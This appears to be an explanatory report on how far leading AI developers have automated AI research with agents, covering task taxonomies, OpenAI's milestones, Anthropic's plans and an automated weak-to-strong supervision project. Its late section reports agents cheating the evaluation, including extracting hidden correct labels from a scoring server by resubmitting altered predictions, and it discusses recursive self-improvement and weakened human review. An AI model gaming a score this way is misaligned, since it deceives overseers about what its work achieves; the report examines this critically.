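# AI agents that do AI research: the leading developers' programmes and how mature they are likely to be by 2027

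## What AI research consists of and what automating it would mean

AI research and development is the work of making and improving AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. The largest developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, now hand a growing part of it to research agents. These are language models that have tools, computing power and a goal, and that plan and carry out research over many steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI R&D automation" for anything from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job. Because the range is so wide, the statement that AI now does AI research means little unless it specifies which parts of the work the agents do and how much people still do.

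### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. Then, in pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

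Post-training turns the base model into one people can work with. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so rewards are easy to assign. Developers alternate this training with evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves. All of this depends on infrastructure, the software and hardware that spread a training run over thousands of chips, catch failures and serve the finished model to users.

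AI developers need research because nobody can work out from first principles which data, network design and rewards work best. They have to experiment, usually on small models first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an idea gets into a core model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful improvements into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out what to try next).

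### Six phases and more than sixty tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher lists tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for this one occupation. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle:

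- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each task carries a rating for how far current AI automates it.

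| Rating | What AI contributes to the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a text |
| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
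| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The three authors assigned the ratings themselves and call the exercise quite subjective. Epoch AI also notes that the post gives its authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. The authors tried to split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over one part long before the other, and took most care over tasks that call for taste, since people disagree about those. The list also describes how people do research now, a limitation that finer splitting would not fix. AI systems might achieve the same results differently. For example, they might never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can pass on what they know in some other way.

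### One idea through the six phases

An invented example illustrates the phases. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and AdamW has been the usual one for language models for years. One of its settings, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and many training recipes hold it constant. Suppose a researcher wonders whether letting the decay fade to zero over the last third of pretraining would work better.

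Somebody has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, since other ideas compete for the same chips. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes why this is hard for agents in particular. They can write candidate code quickly, but training a model to test it can take anything from hours to decades of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). Before any run, an agent in charge of the Decide phase would have to estimate how likely the fading schedule is to help and how much GPU time the test would take, then choose which other ideas to drop for it.

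Design turns the hunch into a fair experiment, which is harder than it sounds. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimisers at four model sizes. Earlier work had claimed that various newer optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and Hall found a smaller advantage when AdamW was well tuned, and attributed part of the confusion to unequal tuning. So the agent would have to search over learning rates as carefully for the old constant setting as for the new schedule. It should also decide in advance how large a gain would count as success.

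The Build phase here consists of a few lines in the optimiser, some configuration files and the code that computes the score. A small mistake can still invalidate a whole series of experiments. In tests of *AlphaLab* (2026), a system for running research campaigns with agents, the small model GPT-5.1-mini never converted its error measure into the required unit. It ran 33 experiments with scores ranging from zero to infinity, and diagnosed the fault only after using up its budget.

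The next phase is carrying out the runs, which Epoch AI divides into monitoring them, keeping the hardware working and keeping the live service reliable. The optimiser test needs mostly monitoring. The agent would submit the jobs, watch the error curves, and work out whether a sudden spike comes from the new schedule or from a failing chip. If necessary, it would restart the run from a saved copy.

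Suppose the small models now reach the same error in 5% fewer steps. To analyse that result, the agent would compare the gain with the usual variation between runs that differ only in their starting random numbers, and check whether the gain holds in a larger model. Wen and Hall found that the fastest optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters (weights) to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that gains can persist when researchers carry the settings over to larger models properly. If a gain fades with size, the agent would therefore need to find out whether the idea is weak or the larger model only had the wrong settings.

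Last, the agent would have to communicate its results by writing up the schedule, the evidence and the remaining doubts for whoever plans the next large training run. If the idea failed, it would record the failure so that nobody uses computing power to test it again. The write-up would then inform another round of Decide, with far more computing power at stake.

A real case in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) closely resembles the story. People gave an agent an open question about better optimisers for pretraining, an existing codebase, several GPUs and a model of 124 million parameters. The agent ran more than 40 experiments, changing one variable at a time, and wrote up each with its goal, hypothesis, method, results and analysis. Its modified optimisers beat both AdamW and the newer Muon throughout training. The agent's work covered most of the cycle from Design to Communicate, though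 people had made the first decision. A model of that size is at the bottom of Wen and Hall's range, where an optimiser's advantage looks largest, so it remains unclear whether the gains would hold for larger models.

### How a research agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on and the user's request. If the model responds by requesting a tool call, for example to run a command or edit a file, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

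A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context window. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. This matters for research because an agent that loses track of earlier failures will repeat them. AlphaLab keeps a "playbook", a document in which it collects lessons across experiments. When its developers removed the playbook as a test, the system had to rediscover what worked.

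The research loop builds on this basic cycle: propose a change, run it, read the result, and revise. In a well-known small example, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an agent work on the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, roughly one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent had one file to modify, one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Critics replied that automated machine learning ("AutoML") had been doing this for years. Karpathy answered that older methods were far weaker, since his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. That seems right, but the whole program was 630 lines long, and Karpathy granted that a frontier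 company's training code is far more complex.

Longer experiments need a different division of labour. *Athanor* (2026), an open system for post-training research, leaves the decisions to the agent, which inspects data, writes training programs and chooses what to run. The surrounding system runs and measures each experiment and recovers it after a crash. Jobs run in the background, so the agent can start others without waiting for one to finish.

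### Four degrees of automation

People can hand over very different amounts of research work to such an agent. It is useful to distinguish four degrees, because "beyond the experimental stage" means something different at each.

With *help on request*, the researcher asks for a function, an explanation or a chart and stays in charge of every step. This is a 1 or a 2 on Epoch AI's scale. Such help is no longer experimental once staff use it every day, and it passed that test some time ago. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily.

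*Delegated tasks* are pieces of work with a clear end, such as "implement the fading schedule and run it at three model sizes". A person assigns the task and comes back hours or days later. OpenAI's "automated research intern" fits this category, since the company defines it as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction. Delegation of this kind is mature if most results on ordinary tasks are usable and checking them takes much less effort than doing the work. A handful of successes picked by the developer would not be enough to show this.

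In *delegated projects*, a person gives the agent a problem ("find us a cheaper pretraining recipe"), and the agent chooses the experiments, abandons some and reports a conclusion. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that works this way by March 2028. To count as more than an experiment, such projects would have to produce conclusions that hold up when others repeat the work and that developers regularly build into their main models. Developers would also need to be able to trust an agent's conclusion that an idea doesn't work, because a mistaken one is hard to notice when nobody returns to the idea.

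In the last degree, the *closed loop*, agents carry out all six phases, including Decide, and build the model that will run the next round. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own, more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic describes a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says it has not reached that point. One successful round would still be an experiment. Going beyond that would take several generations in a row, each better than the last, with people checking the work but not stepping in to fix it. Kahn points out that Karpathy's loop was different because the agent improved a separate, much smaller model and was no better itself at the end.

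### Uplift, and the limits of a score

Automation is how much of the work AI does, while uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. If agents write nine-tenths of a team's code but the team spends most of its time waiting for chips, automation is high and uplift may be slight. Uplift can also be large when automation is limited. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it (METR, 2026).

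Uplift is hard to measure because the quantities that are easy to measure, such as code merged or time saved, are poor guides to how much more useful research gets done. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. In a survey, METR (2026) distinguishes "speed" uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from "value" uplift, the difference in how valuable a person's team or managers would find the work. An agent that takes one minute to draw a chart that would have taken an hour gives a large speed uplift, but almost no value uplift if nobody needed the chart.

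A second distinction is between well-specified tasks and open-ended research. In a well-specified task, somebody sets the goal and the test of success before work starts, as Karpathy did. Open-ended research starts with neither a method nor a ready score. Many real assignments fall in between. The optimiser question in *The Agentic Researcher*, for example, left the method open but could be scored by the model's prediction error on held-out text. A score lets an agent repeat its loop hundreds of times unattended. Without one, somebody has to judge what the result means at the "read the result" step.

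That ability, called research judgement or research taste, consists of choosing worthwhile questions, telling which results to trust, and dropping approaches that are failing. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers who expected roughly this division. All eight thought that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. Agents were doing this at small scale less than two years later.

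Researchers are also trying to automate judgement. *AI Research Preference Models* adds to a research agent a separate model that picks the most promising candidates before they receive computing time, and one version runs small pilot experiments first. This helps an agent choose among solutions to a problem it has been given. Choosing which problems to work on is harder, and an agent has much less to learn from, because feedback may take months to arrive and is seldom a number.

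## The companies' programmes and the dates they have set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want agents that do AI research, but they have committed themselves to different degrees. OpenAI has named a month for each of two milestones. Anthropic says it is handing more and more of its development work to Claude, but gives no date for the end of that process. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

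### OpenAI's two milestones

OpenAI announced its milestones in a livestream in October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these aims as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same dates.

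The following month, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI judged that existing systems seemed closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20%. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That forecast was far too cautious for mathematics, where by September 2026 OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. But computers can't check most conclusions in AI research the way they can check a proof, so this result is only weak evidence that the 2028 date is also too cautious.

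In a spring 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki explained what separates the two milestones. Asked how OpenAI would know that it had an intern, he pointed to how long the system can work on its own and how precisely somebody has to specify the task. An intern can carry out a particular technical idea for improving the models, or a request to run an evaluation differently. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to handle an instruction like "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). In the earlier example of weight decay, an intern would test the fading schedule, while a researcher, told only that pretraining costs too much, would have to think of the schedule or something better.

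The two measures are more closely related than they look. Pachocki pointed out in the same interview that even a well-specified mathematical problem becomes open-ended if it takes a year to solve. Knowing what would count as a solution doesn't show how to start. A system that works for months therefore has to judge whether its unfinished work is likely to lead to a result, which is a large part of research judgement.

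This makes the second milestone a different kind of task from the first. Pachocki thought that OpenAI had the pieces for the intern and mostly needed to put them together. He expected its coding agent, Codex, to become steadily more autonomous and run for longer, and thought that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not far off. For longer work, OpenAI has to teach models to evaluate partial progress and extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose results are hard to check. Pachocki called this a research challenge and was optimistic about it. But it is harder to predict when a research problem will be solved than when existing parts will be put together, so OpenAI's meeting the first date is only modest evidence that it will meet the second.

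OpenAI long used mathematics to steer its work on reasoning, since answers are easy to check and problems can be made as hard as needed. Pachocki believes that skill in mathematical reasoning transfers to AI research, and noted that many of the company's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was shifting its attention from mathematical benchmarks to usefulness in real work, including research. Asked what would still impress him, Pachocki said he was looking for an idea that would intrigue him if someone on his team had proposed it. The internal models had already produced some minor ideas that had an effect.

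OpenAI says it wants to automate research partly because this could lower the cost of advanced intelligence, and partly because an automated researcher could work on alignment, on securing critical infrastructure and on defences against dangerous agents. In his September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Kahn also finds it hard to reconcile with Pachocki's view that confidence in safety must constrain how fast companies scale up their systems. The two positions are compatible as long as safety research keeps up, which OpenAI concedes it cannot assume. If safety research falls behind, the company will have to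 decide which position takes priority.

### The dispute over the research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's claim is open to objection because the company set the goal, chose the measurements and graded the result. Kahn reported that OpenAI had achieved the goal by its own metrics. The objection would be weaker if OpenAI had announced a pass mark in advance, but there was none in Altman's phrase "intern-level", Pachocki's answer about autonomy and specificity, or the September definition. Because that definition uses the word "including", a handful of successes on tasks of several days would satisfy it, even if agents failed at most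 tasks of that length.

OpenAI published evidence on how often its agents succeed, using an AI classifier to judge whether they had done what researchers asked. The success rate generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. The analysis covered only tasks for which OpenAI could establish the true outcome. That probably favours tasks with a clear test of success, which suits a definition limited to well-defined work but leaves out much of what researchers do. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Needing such help is compatible with being an intern, who by definition works under direction. However, these tasks would take a person at most one working day, and the more striking part of OpenAI's claim concerns tasks that would take several days.

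In the same announcement, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is a measure of running time. Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number might sound as if AI were supplying three additional researchers. Kahn read it roughly that way, writing of more than three days of "research output". An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to the count as one that finds a better optimiser, so the figure does not show whether the agents work at the level of an intern.

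Some evidence in OpenAI's favour doesn't rely on its classifier. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work and was comparing the model with real interns, but he was talking about his employer's product. A comparison of tasks also leaves out that companies take on interns to find and train their future researchers. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes similar work across the industry. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own.

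OpenAI probably has an intern by its own definition. But that definition covers what the system can do, not how reliably it does it, and a researcher who delegates a three-day task can plan on a usable result only if the system is reliable. To establish how reliable it is, someone outside the company would need to grade a random sample of the multi-day tasks that researchers actually assign, including failures and unclear cases. OpenAI calls its own measurement efforts preliminary.

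### What OpenAI has promised for March 2028

Descriptions of the second milestone vary. Altman spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher". In September 2026, OpenAI wrote of a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

Others read the date as a more radical promise. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean the delegation of AI research and development to agents inside the companies. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028, citing OpenAI's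 September announcement and an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter.

In its announcement, OpenAI distinguishes an automated researcher under supervision from full recursive self-improvement, and says it does not yet know how to reach the latter safely. It adds that its reasons for automating research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. Pachocki similarly wrote in his essay that the core challenge is not "getting there" but doing so in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Of the four degrees of automation, a supervised researcher corresponds to delegated projects. OpenAI has not set a date for a closed loop, which would go further.

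Pachocki and Clark do consider the further step possible within a similar period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, argues that even full automation over the next few years should be taken seriously. Taking that possibility seriously is very different from setting it as a target, but the two are easy to confuse when the same people discuss both.

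"Under human supervision" could describe very different arrangements. Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into three components: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions, which covers both choosing research directions and approving consequential steps such as a costly training run. A supervisor might read the experiments and question the conclusions, or might approve a summary that one group of agents wrote about another group's work. As of 2026, according to OpenAI, people choose what to research, pick out the ideas and findings that deserve more work, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. OpenAI has not presented this as a commitment for 2028. Pistillo and colleagues note that it remains unclear which decisions the companies will reserve for people however capable the agents become. Until OpenAI settles this, it could meet its 2028 target with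 people closely involved in the research, or with people who sign off proposals they have little time to examine.

### Anthropic: delegation without a date

Anthropic's fullest account is *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro for the Anthropic Institute. It includes a timeline of changes in the company's own work. Staff wrote code and documents by hand until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. By 2025 coding agents were editing whole files, and now agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which Claude builds and trains its own successors, is dated "20XX?". Anthropic does not consider this stage inevitable, but thinks it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

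Anthropic describes the work it is handing over by comparing Claude to an employee who gains experience. A new employee fixes a broken export button because somebody asked for it. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can take an underspecified engineering problem and find its own method, while people still supply the goal. This is close to Pachocki's distinction between an intern and a researcher. Both companies treat an agent's ability to handle vague instructions as a measure of progress, and both place today's agents below the level of choosing what to work on.

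Anthropic then describes three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, either because more computing power and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve.

In another scenario, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. An organisation of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes its evidence points to this scenario. It also expects the slowest remaining steps to limit the overall pace, and has already seen human review become a bottleneck because agents produce so much code.

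The most extreme future is full recursive self-improvement. Computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods would then determine the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this scenario. Capable models might find alignment solutions that people have missed, or the rare faults in the behaviour of today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

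Which of these futures arrives depends largely on research judgement, and Anthropic considers the objection that humans still do the work that matters most. Its main reply is that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is good at this work. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, Anthropic argues, each person could direct far more work than before. Judgement might also be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

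The reply is persuasive for engineering, where a failed attempt wastes little time or computing. It is weaker for experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, because somebody has to choose among incremental steps too, and a bad choice wastes much more. Anthropic's experience suggests the same, since its employees now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. As ideas become easier to carry out, choosing between them takes up more of the remaining work, so a shortage of judgement could hold back progress more than it does now.

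Anthropic has set no target date, but it expects that, if the growth in time horizons continues, systems in 2027 could complete tasks that take a person weeks. Pistillo and colleagues also report that in November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This threshold concerns the speed of research, which can accelerate dramatically while people still choose its direction, so reaching it would not mean that Claude was designing its successor.

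Anthropic hopes that AI able to build itself would bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare. The company also has a competitive motive. In a May 2026 publication that Pistillo and colleagues quote, it predicted that once frontier models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic would welcome the option of a verified slowdown, but this belief gives it a strong reason not to slow down alone.

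Staff at both companies sometimes speak as if recursive self-improvement had already begun. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, calling it "a present phenomenon". OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, and later wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Yet Anthropic's official position in June was "We are not there yet". These statements conflict mostly because they use different definitions. Hubinger was speaking of self-improvement "in the broadest sense", which requires only that a model contribute to the work on its successor. Any developer whose staff use its own coding agents meets that standard. Only self-improvement in the narrower sense, where the model does all the work, would change who controls the research.

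### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's research agents include AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. In a statement that Chan, Winter and colleagues quote, Google also reported that AI plays a part in almost all work on code, configuration, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This would be true whether a researcher asks a chatbot for ten suggestions or an agent runs a project for a week, so the statement doesn't establish where Google stands on the scale from help on request to delegated projects.

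Hassabis has been more cautious than his counterparts about how far methods that work in games will carry over. In chess, a program can easily check whether the moves it plans are legal. "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game," Hassabis said in January 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Some AI research resembles a game, such as making a fixed piece of training code run faster, which offers quick feedback and a score, but deciding what the next model should be good at does not. Hassabis's "few years", counted from 2025, could easily include March 2028, so his forecast doesn't conflict with OpenAI's, though it is much harder to disprove.

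### Other developers and the start-ups

Less is public about the rest of the industry. Companies disclose their progress voluntarily and sporadically, each with its own metrics, as Pistillo and colleagues complain. In the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) called an October report "a rare look" at how AI companies are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

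In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as seeking to close the gap with Anthropic, which had said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In Japan, Sakana AI has opened a research group called the RSI Lab. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* lists it among the companies and engineers who took advantage of the term when it suddenly became popular in mid-2026, and the lab's name is only weak evidence of progress.

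Several start-ups have made automated research their whole purpose. Recursive Superintelligence, based in San Francisco, emerged in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and the aim of creating a recursively self-improving model, according to *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026). Richard Socher, who previously started the chatbot company You.com, launched it, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig has joined him. Socher explained his reasoning to Axios in January, saying that "AI is code, and AI can code" and that anyone who closed that loop correctly could automate the scientific method.

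The slogan leaves out that code is a small part of what makes a language model capable. Most of the effort goes into running experiments to find out which changes to the data, design and training are worth keeping, and those experiments need chips. In an interview that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Brown estimated that if the most brilliant people in the world all worked at one frontier company but had a hundredth of the computing power, there would probably be less progress than there is today. If that is right, a start-up with excellent agents and modest computing power will struggle to keep up with a large developer whose agents are merely good.

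A smaller company, Intology, also states that its goal is "to automate R&D". Its system, Locus, has beaten a human baseline on a test of post-training, though only with huge amounts of computing power, as Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in August. Ricursive Intelligence wants AI to design the chips that train the next generation of AI. Former DeepMind researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded the company, which raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. These sums reflect what investors hope the agents will do.

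The table lists the three large developers' goals and the level of automation each claims today. Anthropic's figure uses a scale like Epoch AI's, on which work that Claude "leads" is at level 4, one level below full automation.

| Company | Stated goal | Date | Degree of automation claimed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern: well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time | September 2026; reached, by OpenAI's own measurements | Delegated tasks, often with human intervention; people set priorities and judge results |
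| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Not reached; OpenAI reports "strong progress" |
| Anthropic | Delegate a growing share of AI development to Claude; full self-improvement is a possible outcome, not a set target | None ("20XX?") | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development work (August 2026); no measured part is fully autonomous |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI researcher, as an expectation of Hassabis's | "A few years away" (said in 2025) | AI contributes to almost all coding, technical design and research ideas, to varying degrees |

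## Published cases of agents doing AI research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published cases of agents doing AI research, with very different amounts of detail. Claims about delegated work are easier to judge when a developer describes a project in detail, including what people gave the agents and what the agents produced. The fullest account is of an Anthropic project from April 2026, in which agents far outscored two human researchers on an AI safety problem. Anthropic also reported where the agents cheated and where their methods failed.

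### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

Developers train today's models partly on human judgements of their answers, but future models may become much more capable than the people judging them. Researchers can't yet study that situation directly, so they use a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model takes the human's place and labels training examples, some of them wrongly. A larger model then learns from those labels. It might copy the small model's mistakes, or the labels might bring out abilities it already has.

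Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the score for this problem, the "performance gap recovered". Its floor is the weak teacher's own performance. Its ceiling is the performance the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score is the share of the distance between them that a method covers:

(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97. A score near 1 means that bad labels worked almost as well as correct ones, not that the student is nearly always right.

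People did a lot of work before the agents started. According to their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two small open models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, so that each training run would take less than two hours. They built three sets of either-or questions: which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematical answer is correct, and whether a program is correct. They also removed patterns that would give the answers away. Two of them then spent seven days using the chat questions to tune four methods from earlier research, and their best score was 0.23.

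Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, tools for training models, the code for the human baselines, and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. They themselves proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. Anthropic kept the correct labels out of their workspaces, so they had to send predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined running time, they reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

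One of their methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, using the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model predicts the same label. It corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and then uses the improved student to correct them again. This method scored 0.78. A more unusual method, which scored 0.75, favours training examples whose label matches the labels of other examples that the strong model represents as similar. According to Wen and colleagues, the agents succeeded in many directions that the human authors had expected to fail.

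The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 probably overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods to the test questions. Anyone who picks the top scorer from hundreds of variants is picking partly for luck. But luck can't explain the best method's results on questions it was not developed on. With only its settings adjusted, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47, twice the human baseline, in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

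### The failed transfer and the cheating

Anthropic then tested whether the agents' work would help with a real product. It applied one idea to Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. The full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production".

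That is accurate, but the trial was limited. It tested a method that treats the teacher as unreliable, which works only if the strong model has preferences clear enough to overrule the teacher. On the production data, those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited them too crudely, by making the model choose A or B without any reasoning. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account gives it a score of 0.78, well below the best, so the company may never have tried the strongest method at scale.

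Even so, the failed transfer matters more than the 0.97 for judging how mature the agents are. A developer has little use for a method that works only on two small models, and Wen and colleagues found the agents particularly good at discovering tricks specific to the data and models they were given. They suggest making agents test their ideas on several datasets as they go. That should help, though every experiment would take more compute.

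The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, which bypassed the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Another agent extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had foreseen none of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only with very strict limits, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

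Somebody therefore had to read the methods as well as the scores. Wen and colleagues report that this took far less time than coming up with the ideas themselves would have, as it must for delegation to be worthwhile. They add that this may change, since agents that optimise only for a score could eventually produce methods that people can't follow.

People contributed more than Anthropic later suggested when it wrote that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." The researchers picked a problem that the company itself describes as unusually well suited to automation, and they built a test that was hard to cheat. They also gave the agents vague starting directions. Without these, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. More detailed instructions did harm, because when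 the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full training runs instead of first checking an idea with a small experiment.

Anthropic has called the project the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The method was open, but the measure of success was set from the start, as it was for the optimiser question in *The Agentic Researcher*. Anthropic also suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when each experiment takes two hours on a small model, but much less so for large training runs.

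### How AlphaEvolve works

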